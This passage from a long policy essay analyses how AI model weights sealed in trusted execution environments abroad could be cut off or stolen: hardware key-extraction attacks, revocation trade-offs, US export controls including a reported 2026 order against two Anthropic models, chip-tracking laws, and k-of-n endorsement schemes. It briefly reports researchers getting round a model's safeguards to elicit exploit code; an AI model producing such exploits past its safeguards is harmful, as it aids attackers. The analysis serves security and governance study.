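CENSUS tested whether the evidence was consistent. It did not try to break into the chips, and it rented the machines from Google, so its results provide little information about whether the chips can withstand physical tampering by the host.

### Why weak hardware strengthens the chipmaker

Because Intel and AMD cannot patch these physical flaws on existing chips, the main remedy for an extracted key is to stop trusting it. Intel did this in November 2025, when it revoked the key behind the TEE.fail bot. A model owner that takes the attacks seriously will want its verifier to receive such revocations within hours, which would let the chipmaker stop key releases just as quickly.

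The conflict arises because the maximum age at which the verifier accepts revocation data determines both how long a host has to respond when its chipmaker stops publishing and how long a thief could use a stolen key after the chipmaker revokes it. If the limit is 30 days, each could have up to 30 days. Cutting it to 24 hours would limit the thief to a day, but would also leave the host no more than a day to find a solution.

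CENSUS encountered the same conflict when it compared an external key broker with a key sealed inside the virtual machine. It listed the sealed key's lack of revocation as a weakness, but a host state worried about a cutoff would choose the sealed key mainly for that reason.

But a host that forges an attestation gets the key within seconds, and even revoking the server's certificate the next morning will not bring the weights back. Revocation would protect only later models, or new versions encrypted under a different key, and only if somebody discovered the theft. A state that had stolen the weights would have good reason to hide the theft.

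Fast revocation is more useful against keys stolen elsewhere. An attacker could extract an attestation key from any Intel server and use it to impersonate one of the host's machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest giving secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure, a defence that does not involve the chipmaker. If the broker released the weights' key only to the host's registered servers, an attestation key stolen from any other server would be useless. The owner could then accept older revocation data with less risk.

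Such a list is especially useful with AMD processors, because AMD's revocation lists cannot revoke an individual chip. If somebody stole one chip's seed, the broker could remove that chip from its own list.

Registration does not prevent theft by the host, because the host's own servers are on the list. It also does not remove the need for patches. Fabricked and Mior came out about five months apart, and after each disclosure a careful owner would want to stop releasing keys to vulnerable machines. A host relying on stored certificates might then need new firmware from AMD, and a certificate for it, within months. More frequent breaks of the hardware shorten the time a host can safely operate without the chipmaker.

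The attacks also make it easier to disguise a politically motivated revocation, because an accusation of key extraction sounds plausible when a $159 device can do similar damage. Battering RAM left no trace, according to KU Leuven, so an accused host could not clear itself by handing over the server's logs.

### Guards and seals

Sceptics conclude that a TEE cannot protect weights from a state at all. In a less pessimistic essay, Gloria Z writes that years of testing, together with more open hardware designs, could fix most of the known flaws, but she finds no settled answer to the chipmakers' control of the root keys. That problem would remain even if physical attacks became impossible.

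Defenders of today's hardware reply that physical attacks require access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, notes that servers in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. According to the Ritual employee's essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in a device, fit it to a live server and collect the results, and several people would probably know. After WireTap and TEE.fail, every blockchain network that published a response either restricted who could run its machines or had already done so.

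Guards help only if they answer to someone who wants the weights kept secret. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, argued that a cloud company would not steal from customers because one whistleblower could destroy its business. A host state has no such business to lose, and it can classify the operation and prosecute the whistleblower. For guards to protect the weights from a host state, the model owner or a neutral body would have to supervise the building.

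Supervision would have to begin before the servers arrive. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during delivery and visits by technicians among the ways to install their device. Repairs create more opportunities to install it. At the failure rates of 2–5% a month that IBM reported, 1,000 servers would need 20 to 50 repairs a month, and an inspector would have to watch whenever somebody opened a case.

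Inspectors would also need to know that the chip sending an attestation is in the guarded building. Attestation identifies hardware and software but does not show where they are. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden had tested seven ways to tie an attestation to a network connection, and that none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. A register of serial numbers, checked in person, would help inspectors confirm which chips are in the building.

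Seals and tamper-evident enclosures could reduce the number of inspectors needed, but they reveal a theft instead of preventing it. If an attack takes 15 minutes and an inspector checks the seals once a week, the weights may have been stolen days before the inspector finds a broken seal. The seals would still deter a host that expects to receive better models later, since being caught once could end the arrangement. They would deter a host much less if it thought it was about to lose access anyway, so an impending cutoff could give a state its strongest reason to steal the weights.

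The laboratory results cannot settle how well such a system would work. The researchers could open their servers freely, with nobody watching. They established that the attacks are possible, cheap and quick, but not how often a team could carry one out in front of cameras, or whether the people involved would keep the secret. Many of the demonstrations also targeted blockchain systems or small test programs, so they did not measure how hard it would be to steal a large model from a rack of GPUs. The results also do not set an upper limit on what a state could do, because an intelligence agency can spend far more than a university and has no reason to publish.

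Supervision would also give the host evidence that the chips cannot provide. If a chipmaker revoked a server's certificate for alleged key theft, the host could point to unbroken seals and an independent inspector's records. A neutral broker would then have evidence from both sides when deciding whether to overrule the revocation.

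## Laws and government orders that could direct a chipmaker

Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies, so the US government is best placed to order them to stop supporting a host state's machines. It could use export controls, which require a company to get a licence to send certain items abroad, or sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular countries, companies or people. Congress didn't write either body of law with attestation in mind, and how much of a chipmaker's support they cover is unsettled. That uncertainty might not protect a host state for long. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of two AI models within hours, under an order whose legal basis lawyers disputed.

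### Letters that take effect at once

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The department can already block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to a guide to pending bills in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

Changing export rules normally involves public notice and a comment period. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can skip these steps by sending a company an "is informed" letter, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The company immediately needs a licence for any export the letter describes. The letters are confidential, so a host state might learn of one only when its supplier stopped responding. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment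 bound for China, according to Just Security, an online law journal.

The government also has informal influence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions that the government took a 10% stake in Intel in 2025. A company may do what the government asks without an order when the government is both its regulator and a shareholder.

### The order to Anthropic

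Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

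David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could help make a working cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

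At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

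Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but would obey it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

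Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to examine the order's legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Lutnick had relied on two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to all foreign nationals. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

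The essay also questioned whether giving someone access to a model is an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code. Members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June about what they described as a significant new application of export-control authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

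The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

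By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to some new models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. Foreign customers had lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its government, and had to wait for the two to settle it.

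### If the letter had gone to a chipmaker

Commerce could send a chipmaker the same kind of letter, with as little notice and the same penalties. According to RUSI, Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A host state could ask a chipmaker for the same promise. But a lawsuit takes far longer than 90 minutes, and the chipmaker would probably obey the order until a court suspended it.

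A chipmaker might be able to obey an order more precisely than Anthropic did. Nvidia could refuse one host and keep serving others, while Intel and AMD would more likely stop issuing new certificates for that host's machines.

An 18-day refusal would have done limited damage to a well-prepared host. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers that each restart about once every 60 days, about 740 would still have been running when the refusal ended. Intel's data is valid for 30 days, so it would have lasted all 18 days if the host had downloaded it just beforehand, but Nvidia's answers would have expired after 24 hours.

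A host state could face an order that lasts longer than this one did. Rozenshtein noted that the US government had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic's models also had hundreds of millions of users. A dispute over one foreign state's servers would put much less pressure on the US government.

The order to Anthropic was also only a prohibition. Refusing to issue a certificate or a status answer would be similar, because the chipmaker would only have to stop supplying it. To revoke a certificate, however, a chipmaker has to sign a statement that verifiers should no longer trust it, and an export licensing rule does not obviously oblige anyone to do that. The distinction would matter little to an Nvidia customer, because a strict verifier withholds the key whether Nvidia revokes a certificate or stops answering.

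If the model owner is American, the government can target the owner more easily than the chipmaker. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Sending them to servers abroad resembles an ordinary export much more than answering a prompt does. An order to the chipmaker would matter most if the owner were outside American jurisdiction, or if a neutral broker abroad already held the key.

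### Whether attestation counts as an export

No published ruling appears to settle whether a chipmaker needs a licence to provide attestation to a foreign state. Lawyers would have to argue by analogy, and the answer may differ for each thing the chipmaker supplies.

Firmware and drivers come closest to what the regulations already cover, because they are software that a company sends abroad. A rule BIS introduced in November 2026 applies to certain advanced chips and "associated software and technology", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It is unclear whether that phrase includes drivers that keep finished chips running or only software for designing and making chips. The regulations also exempt widely available software, which probably covers a driver that anyone can download but is less likely to cover a patch that Nvidia prepares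 for one customer.

Certificates are harder to classify. The exemption for widely available material might cover a revocation list that anyone can download, but a certificate for new firmware isn't available to anyone until AMD creates it. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of an AI model's answers. Commerce could likewise argue that a certificate is technology because a host needs it to use a sealed chip as intended.

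Online verification looks more like a service. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and a "release" of technology normally means that someone receives the technology itself, as the Harvard Law Review essay explains. Nvidia's verification service receives evidence about a GPU and returns a signed result, so the host learns nothing about how the chip works. If so, ordinary export controls would not apply. The same objection applied to Anthropic's models, but Anthropic still cut off its customers.

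Sanctions law covers services more clearly. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, and a similar ban could stop an American company from verifying machines for a sanctioned state. The Treasury would first need a legal basis for sanctioning that state, and it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Congress also barred it from restricting "informational materials" under its main sanctions statute, and whether a signed certificate would qualify is untested. American certificate authorities interpreted their duties very differently when dealing with Russian websites in 2022, so Intel, AMD and Nvidia might also disagree about what the law requires.

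### Chips already installed abroad

BIS evidently believes that its authority can extend to chips after delivery. In May 2026, it issued guidance on chips that some data centres might have received without the required licence. The data centres did not have to stop using or servicing those chips "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026). The wording implies that BIS could later tell them to stop. If it did, a chipmaker might decide that supplying patches or certificates for the chips counted as servicing them.

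The November rule goes further, requiring a licence for any data centre in the world that uses the covered chips to give too much computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop foreign companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Data centres that already exceeded this limit had 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

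A host state could therefore buy its chips lawfully and later need American permission because of the users it serves with them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also added licence requirements for sending advanced chips and related software and technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS can add more countries. Three Singapore government agencies were among the early customers for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, so the rule already applies to a country that runs sealed models.

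The remote-access controls may need a stronger legal basis. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, but the bill was still pending in early December. Even if it becomes law, verifying a chip that a host already owns may not count as giving the host remote access.

### From a denial of kill switches to Fleet Intelligence

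On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips. But the regulator's objection would apply to any chip that a foreign government could locate or disable.

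Nvidia replied on 5 August in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit any hidden control. He distinguished such controls from optional software that the customer manages, such as a tool for finding or wiping a lost phone.

Reber's denial is consistent with how attestation works, because a GPU still runs after Nvidia revokes its certificate. Nvidia can truthfully say it has no kill switch and still have considerable power to cut off a host state's AI access if that state depends on sealed weights.

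Nvidia moved gradually towards locating chips, which is a different function. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a proposed tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

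Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, gave a different account, saying that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this. In October, it described the known diversion of controlled American products as very small compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

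Political pressure then increased sharply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the United States for alleged smuggling. He returned 11 days later. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (specialist AI cloud providers) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and let customers verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. On 3 December, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

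Nvidia's announcement describes no way for Fleet Intelligence to disable a GPU. Location data could still help Nvidia decide which GPUs' certificates to revoke through its existing system, for example if an audit found a GPU in the wrong country. The new requirement could apply to a local cloud company that runs machines for a host state, but it may not cover a ministry that buys and runs its own servers, since the announcement mentions only neoclouds.

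### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks by law. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval leaders needed to attach the act, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill. Eastland, who reported this for Bloomberg, expected the final text within days. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

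The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. It would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a prohibited destination. Commerce would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country, so servers that a host state already owns would apparently be exempt unless they changed hands.

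The March version would also have Commerce set up a system for reporting to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted a chip, after a reasonable time for repairs. A GPU behind an air gap cannot signal its location to anyone outside, so it might trigger a report. A host state that wanted to keep its servers offline would need Commerce to accept inspections instead. Rehman argues that inspections should be unannounced, because owners who know the date can move chips beforehand.

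Infobae reported that the mechanism would locate chips without disabling them. A second stage could go further. Under the March version, Commerce would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more years to require any it considered appropriate. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the committee's supporters described this as a study of further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer. The provisions that Rehman quotes neither require a disabling mechanism nor rule one out. If Congress enacts the same deadlines in December 2026, Commerce could impose an enhanced requirement as late as the end of 2030.

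### A licence to operate

In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. In November 2026, he said he would introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Each GPU would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

This would give the US government a much stronger power than refusing attestation does. A model owner can tell its verifier to ignore a revocation, but no outside verifier could overrule a check inside the chip. The host would also lose its public models, which attestation never affects. A host state's position would depend on details Foster has not published, such as how long a licence would last and whether a chip could check a stored copy offline. A five-year licence would leave a host with far more freedom than one that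 needed weekly renewal.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does to a chip | Can the host still run public models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia has announced it as a requirement for neoclouds outside the US | Locates it | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Awaiting a vote as part of the defence bill | Locates it, or lets inspectors check it | Yes |
| Refusal of attestation | Possible now | Leaves it running, but strict verifiers withhold the key to sealed weights | Yes |
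| Foster's operating licence | Planned for 2027 | Prevents an unlicensed chip from connecting | Probably not |

### The case for keeping such a power

Supporters of stronger controls point to the scale of smuggling. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China. Even if American officials located those chips, they could not seize them in China. If the chips stopped working without a valid licence, smugglers would have much less to sell.

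The evidence that location checks would work is stronger than the evidence that remote disabling would be safe. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, says working prototypes of location checks already run on Nvidia's H100. It also says chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location data would take little technical change. A disabling mechanism has to meet a higher standard, because anyone who stole its control key could shut down lawful data centres. Reber's warning about hidden controls applies even to a mechanism the government announces.

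The other argument is that a host state might misuse a sealed model, for example to plan cyberattacks, and other governments would want a way to stop it. Anthropic said in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts. But the owner of a sealed model can already refuse the key, so the chipmaker's power adds something mainly when a neutral broker holds the key instead. That power doesn't help once someone has stolen the weights, because a thief can run them without attestation, and only a control inside the chip, like Foster's, could stop that.

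Using such powers also has a drawback for the United States. RUSI argues that the June order could push other countries towards models with public weights, including Chinese ones. A host state that saw Anthropic's customers lose access overnight would have reason to prefer a weaker model that nobody could withdraw.

The smuggling argument supports disabling illegally diverted chips, but it offers little support for cutting off a host state that bought its chips lawfully and keeps them where it said it would. Congress could limit the power to disable chips to those that have been diverted, and require that an accused owner get a chance to present evidence first. The Commerce Department could still send "is informed" letters unless Congress restricted that power too.

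## Proposals for sharing the power to vouch for existing chips

A host state and a model owner can reduce a chipmaker's cutoff power without waiting for new hardware, because the verifier decides whose signatures to accept. They could run the verifier together, have several independent endorsers sign for each chip, or record each chip's key on delivery so that they no longer have to ask the chipmaker about it. Companies and researchers have built most of the parts, mainly for CPUs, but nobody appears to have combined them for an AI server with GPUs. All of these designs still rely on the chipmaker for security patches.

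### A verifier that both sides run

Intel's newer attestation scheme, DCAP, already allows this. Intel built it partly for networks that cannot reach internet services while they are running. According to Intel's *infrastructure setup* guide, any party can verify a TDX attestation.

Anjuna's product for isolated AMD servers is a working example. The isolated server produces a file describing the certificates it needs. Someone takes that file to a connected computer, downloads the certificates from AMD and carries them back. The server then sends them with every attestation, so the verifier never has to download them from AMD. Anjuna's verifier can hold a revocation list for each of AMD's last three generations of server processor.

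A joint verifier could store much of Nvidia's data too. Nvidia's manifest service has a public index, so the parties could copy the manifests for every driver and firmware version they expect to use. The IETF wiki describes a manifest for one Nvidia network card whose signing certificate is valid until the end of 2039, but the GPU certificates in Intel's sample expire in late 2027. The live status answers for GPUs are still the hardest data to store, and Nvidia's own way of storing them, Trust Outpost, requires Nvidia's agreement.

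Unlike a certificate, which records the lasting fact that a key belongs to a chip, a revocation list goes out of date. It records which certificates the issuer had withdrawn by a certain date, so it cannot include a key stolen the following week. The old list's signature remains valid, and a host that controls the verifier's network connection could hide a revocation by letting only that list through. Anjuna's verifier refuses to replace a list with an earlier one, but that rule does not help if no new list ever arrives. The verifier can detect an outdated list only if the list has an expiry date.

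A verifier cannot distinguish a host that blocks new lists from a chipmaker that has stopped publishing them. To find out which has happened, the host, the model owner and a neutral body could each try to download the list from a different country. If none found a newer one, they would know that the chipmaker had stopped. They could agree beforehand that the last list would then stay in force for a fixed period, such as a year.

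They would also have to agree on how to combine their decisions. If the broker needs approval from both the host's verifier and the owner's, the owner can still cut off the host. If either approval is enough, the host can approve a fake machine. If a neutral body ran a third verifier, they could require approval from any two of the three.

With a joint verifier, the chipmaker can no longer stop the model by closing an online service or an account, and the parties can decide what to do about expired files. But the verifier still checks each chip against the chipmaker's certificates, so a revocation creates the same dilemma as for any other verifier.

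### Checking each chip once, at delivery

The parties could avoid that dilemma by no longer relying on the chipmaker to vouch for a chip once it has arrived. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has a draft specification for this, written by contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. When a device arrives, the data centre's operator checks the vendor's certificate and then signs its own certificate for the device. From then on, verifiers can rely on the operator's root key instead of the vendor's. The operator has to trust the vendor only when it signs.

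The draft aims for security rather than independence from the vendor. If a thief stole the vendor's root key, verifiers that trusted the operator's root could keep accepting devices that were already enrolled. Enrolment protects the model owner as well as the host, because a false certificate that the chipmaker issued later would not get a machine onto the list. Revocation mainly threatens the host, but enrolment is one of the few measures that both sides have a reason to want.

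For a host state, it could work as follows:

1. Inspectors from both sides receive the sealed servers and record their serial numbers.
2. They start each server and request an attestation containing a fresh random number.
3. They check the result against the chipmakers' certificates, revocation lists and patch data, which each side has downloaded separately.
4. They record the public key of every processor and GPU, and each side signs a certificate for it.
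5. From that day, the verifier accepts only attestations that lead back to a recorded key, and it no longer asks the chipmakers about those keys.

In the fourth step, a device can ask for a certificate by sending its public key with a matching signature, but that proves only that somebody holds the private key. The host could submit a key from an ordinary computer, so the draft has the chip sign the whole request, including the inspectors' random number, with a key that the vendor has already certified.

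The draft does not cover revocation, so the parties would need their own procedure for removing a stolen key. Someone would still have to judge accusations of key theft, but the parties could choose the judge and the standard of evidence before any dispute began.

How long a record stays valid also depends on which key the inspectors record. A record of the identity key burned into a GPU should last as long as the GPU. AMD's chip keys change with the firmware, so the inspectors would have to enrol each chip again after a security update. They could do some of this early by getting the public keys from AMD's certificates for later patch levels. Intel servers would probably need repeat visits too, because each certificate covers one patch level.

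If AMD kept publishing firmware for everyone but refused certificates to one host, inspectors could watch the update and then vouch for the new key themselves. Their evidence would be weaker than at delivery, because it would depend on their having watched the right machine rather than on AMD's signature.

### Whether today's chips have room for a second certificate

Nvidia's GPUs produce attestations using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for checking the identity of computer components. DMTF, the standards body behind SPDM, explains in a white paper that a component can have up to eight slots, each holding a complete certificate chain. The manufacturer fills slot 0. An administrator can claim ownership of the component by putting a chain in one of the other seven. In the version of SPDM that the white paper covers, the chains in all slots must certify the same key,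 so a verifier could check one attestation against either the manufacturer's root or the administrator's.

Only slot 0 is compulsory, however, and Nvidia's support for the others is uneven. Customers can add their own certificate chains to two of its networking products, according to Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* and *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. But one of BlueField's management interfaces can request signed measurements only through slot 0, according to Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*. Nvidia also makes separate security chips that attest other parts of a server. Its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, updated in March 2026, rules out certificates from anyone else on those chips. Nvidia's *SPDM DSP0274* lists the commands that its network devices accept, which include one for reading certificates but none for installing them, so a customer would have to install them some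 other way.

For GPUs, the best public evidence is Nvidia's open driver code. In Nvidia's *SPDM Object Module*, dated 2022 to 2024, the driver uses the default slot to open its protected session with the GPU. The code does not show whether a GPU has other slots that a customer could fill. The driver never checks the certificate chain itself, and its own checking function approves whatever it receives. According to a comment in the code, checking the chain is the verifier's job.

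The slots are therefore convenient but not essential. In the Open Compute Project's draft, storing the new certificate on the device is the preferred option, but verifiers could get it in other ways. A model owner could keep the enrolled GPU keys in a file next to its verifier, and the GPU would not need to store any record of its enrollment. Nvidia's standard checking software would not accept this file in place of a live status answer, so someone would have to write a verifier that did. This looks possible with current GPUs, but no published test shows it working.

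AMD designed its first version of SEV to give each server a platform key with two signatures, one traceable to AMD's root and the other to the root of the server's owner. Under AMD's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization API* (2020), the owner asks the firmware for a signing request, signs it with its own certificate authority and loads the resulting certificate into the server. The open-source tool *sevctl* can do this with a few commands on AMD's first generation of EPYC server processors.

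AMD's signature showed that the chip was genuine, and the owner's showed who controlled the server. *Attestation*, a guide that accompanies an open-source library for SEV, describes a customer checking both. A host state and a model owner could have used the owner's signature for enrolment by controlling the owner's key jointly and checking only that signature after delivery. This arrangement would have had limits, because the server had room for only one owner, AMD had to certify the chip through an online service during set-up, and a factory reset erased the platform's certificates and keys.

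SEV-SNP, the technology that a model owner would choose today, no longer has this option. The certificate chain that the IETF wiki describes leads only to AMD's root and has no place for an owner's signature. Enrolment on current AMD servers would therefore have to use a separate list, as it would on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD and Nvidia may restore the option in later products, since their employees helped to write the Open Compute Project's draft, though its section on confidential computing is still blank. The CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* already sets aside slots for an owner and a tenant in Caliptra, an open design for the security core of new chips.

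### Requiring several endorsers

Enrolment passes the power to vouch for a chip from the chipmaker to whoever signs the new certificates. A host with sole signing power could enrol a fake machine and take the model's weights, while a model owner with that power could refuse to enrol a replacement server. The parties could instead name *n* endorsers and accept a chip once any *k* of them have signed.

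If a chip needs endorsements from *k* of *n* endorsers, a false endorsement takes *k* colluders. Blocking a genuine chip takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, enough to leave fewer than *k* willing signers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, each takes three endorsers. Under a 1-of-5 rule, a single dishonest endorser could vouch for a fake machine, but all five would have to refuse to block a genuine chip. Under a 5-of-5 rule, all five would have to collude to vouch for a fake machine, but any one of them could block a genuine chip.

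The number of endorsers needed for theft and the number needed for a cutoff always add up to *n* + 1. For a given number of endorsers, the parties can therefore make theft harder only by making a cutoff easier. Adding endorsers can make both harder. For example, a 5-of-9 rule requires five endorsers for either one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each endorser has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to sign and a 10% chance of wrongly signing, independently of the others.

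| Rule | Refusals needed to block | Colluders needed to deceive | Chance of a wrongful block | Chance of a false endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One endorser | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

A rule of 3 of 5 cuts both risks by more than 90% compared with a single endorser, but it may not be the best choice, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. If a leak of the weights is 20 times as bad as a loss of access, as in the earlier example of a disputed revocation, 4 of 5 is better. Compared with 3 of 5, it raises the chance of a wrongful block to about 8%, but it lowers the chance of a false endorsement to about 0.05% and halves the total expected harm. A host that cares only about access would want a lower threshold, so the parties will probably disagree about *k*.

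The calculation also depends on the endorsers being independent. If three of the five are American companies, one order from the US government could block a chip under the 3 of 5 rule, and the same three could vouch for a false one. If two endorsers came from the owner's country, two from the host's and one from a neutral state, the neutral endorser would decide every dispute between the two sides, and both governments would have reason to pressure it. With one endorser from each side and three from different neutral countries, either side would have to win over two of the three.

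An endorser that closes down has the same effect as one that refuses to sign. Under a rule of 3 of 5, if one endorser closes and nobody replaces it, refusals by two others are enough to block a chip. The parties could reduce this risk by collecting all five signatures at delivery. Each signature would then count unless its endorser actively withdrew it, even if the endorser later closed.

A harder problem is that the endorsers may all rely on the same evidence, since none of them can look inside a finished processor to confirm that it is genuine. If all five only check Nvidia's certificate, one false certificate deceives them all, so Nvidia could cheat at delivery without help from any endorser. The endorsers would need other evidence, such as records of who had held the servers since they left the factory. After delivery, cheating would require the stated number of colluders, because a new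 false certificate from Nvidia would no longer add anything to the list.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The internet already has a root key that several people must unlock together. It belongs to DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets a computer check that the address it receives for a website is authentic. DNSSEC's chain of signatures ends at this one key, much as an attestation ends at a chipmaker's key. The non-profit ICANN has kept the root key in tamper-resistant devices since 2010, at one site in California and another in Virginia.

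About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the keys that the system will use in the coming months. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, who come from many countries, and at least three must take part to activate the device. ICANN's staff control the building and the safes, so the volunteers cannot use the key on their own. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the records.

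By the *k*-of-*n* formula, blocking a ceremony at one site would take refusals from five of its seven volunteers. ICANN could then use the other site, so blocking ceremonies at both would take ten of the 14.

The system also kept running in April 2020, when the pandemic prevented most volunteers from travelling. ICANN held a ceremony with a smaller group and signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. Endorsers of chips could similarly sign certificates that last well beyond their next planned meeting, which would give the host time to respond if they could not meet. However, a longer-lasting certificate also gives a thief more time to use a stolen key, unless the verifier has another way to reject the key.

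The ceremony is a much weaker model for resisting a government. Both sites are in the United States and ICANN is a California corporation, so one government could close both rooms no matter where the volunteers live. Endorsers of chips would need to keep their signing keys in different countries as well as recruit people from them. ICANN's volunteers also carry out a routine task that almost everyone agrees on. They do not have to decide whether a state has stolen a key, so a ceremony that runs smoothly four times a year is little evidence of how a group would handle that accusation.

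### Registries that link chips to buildings

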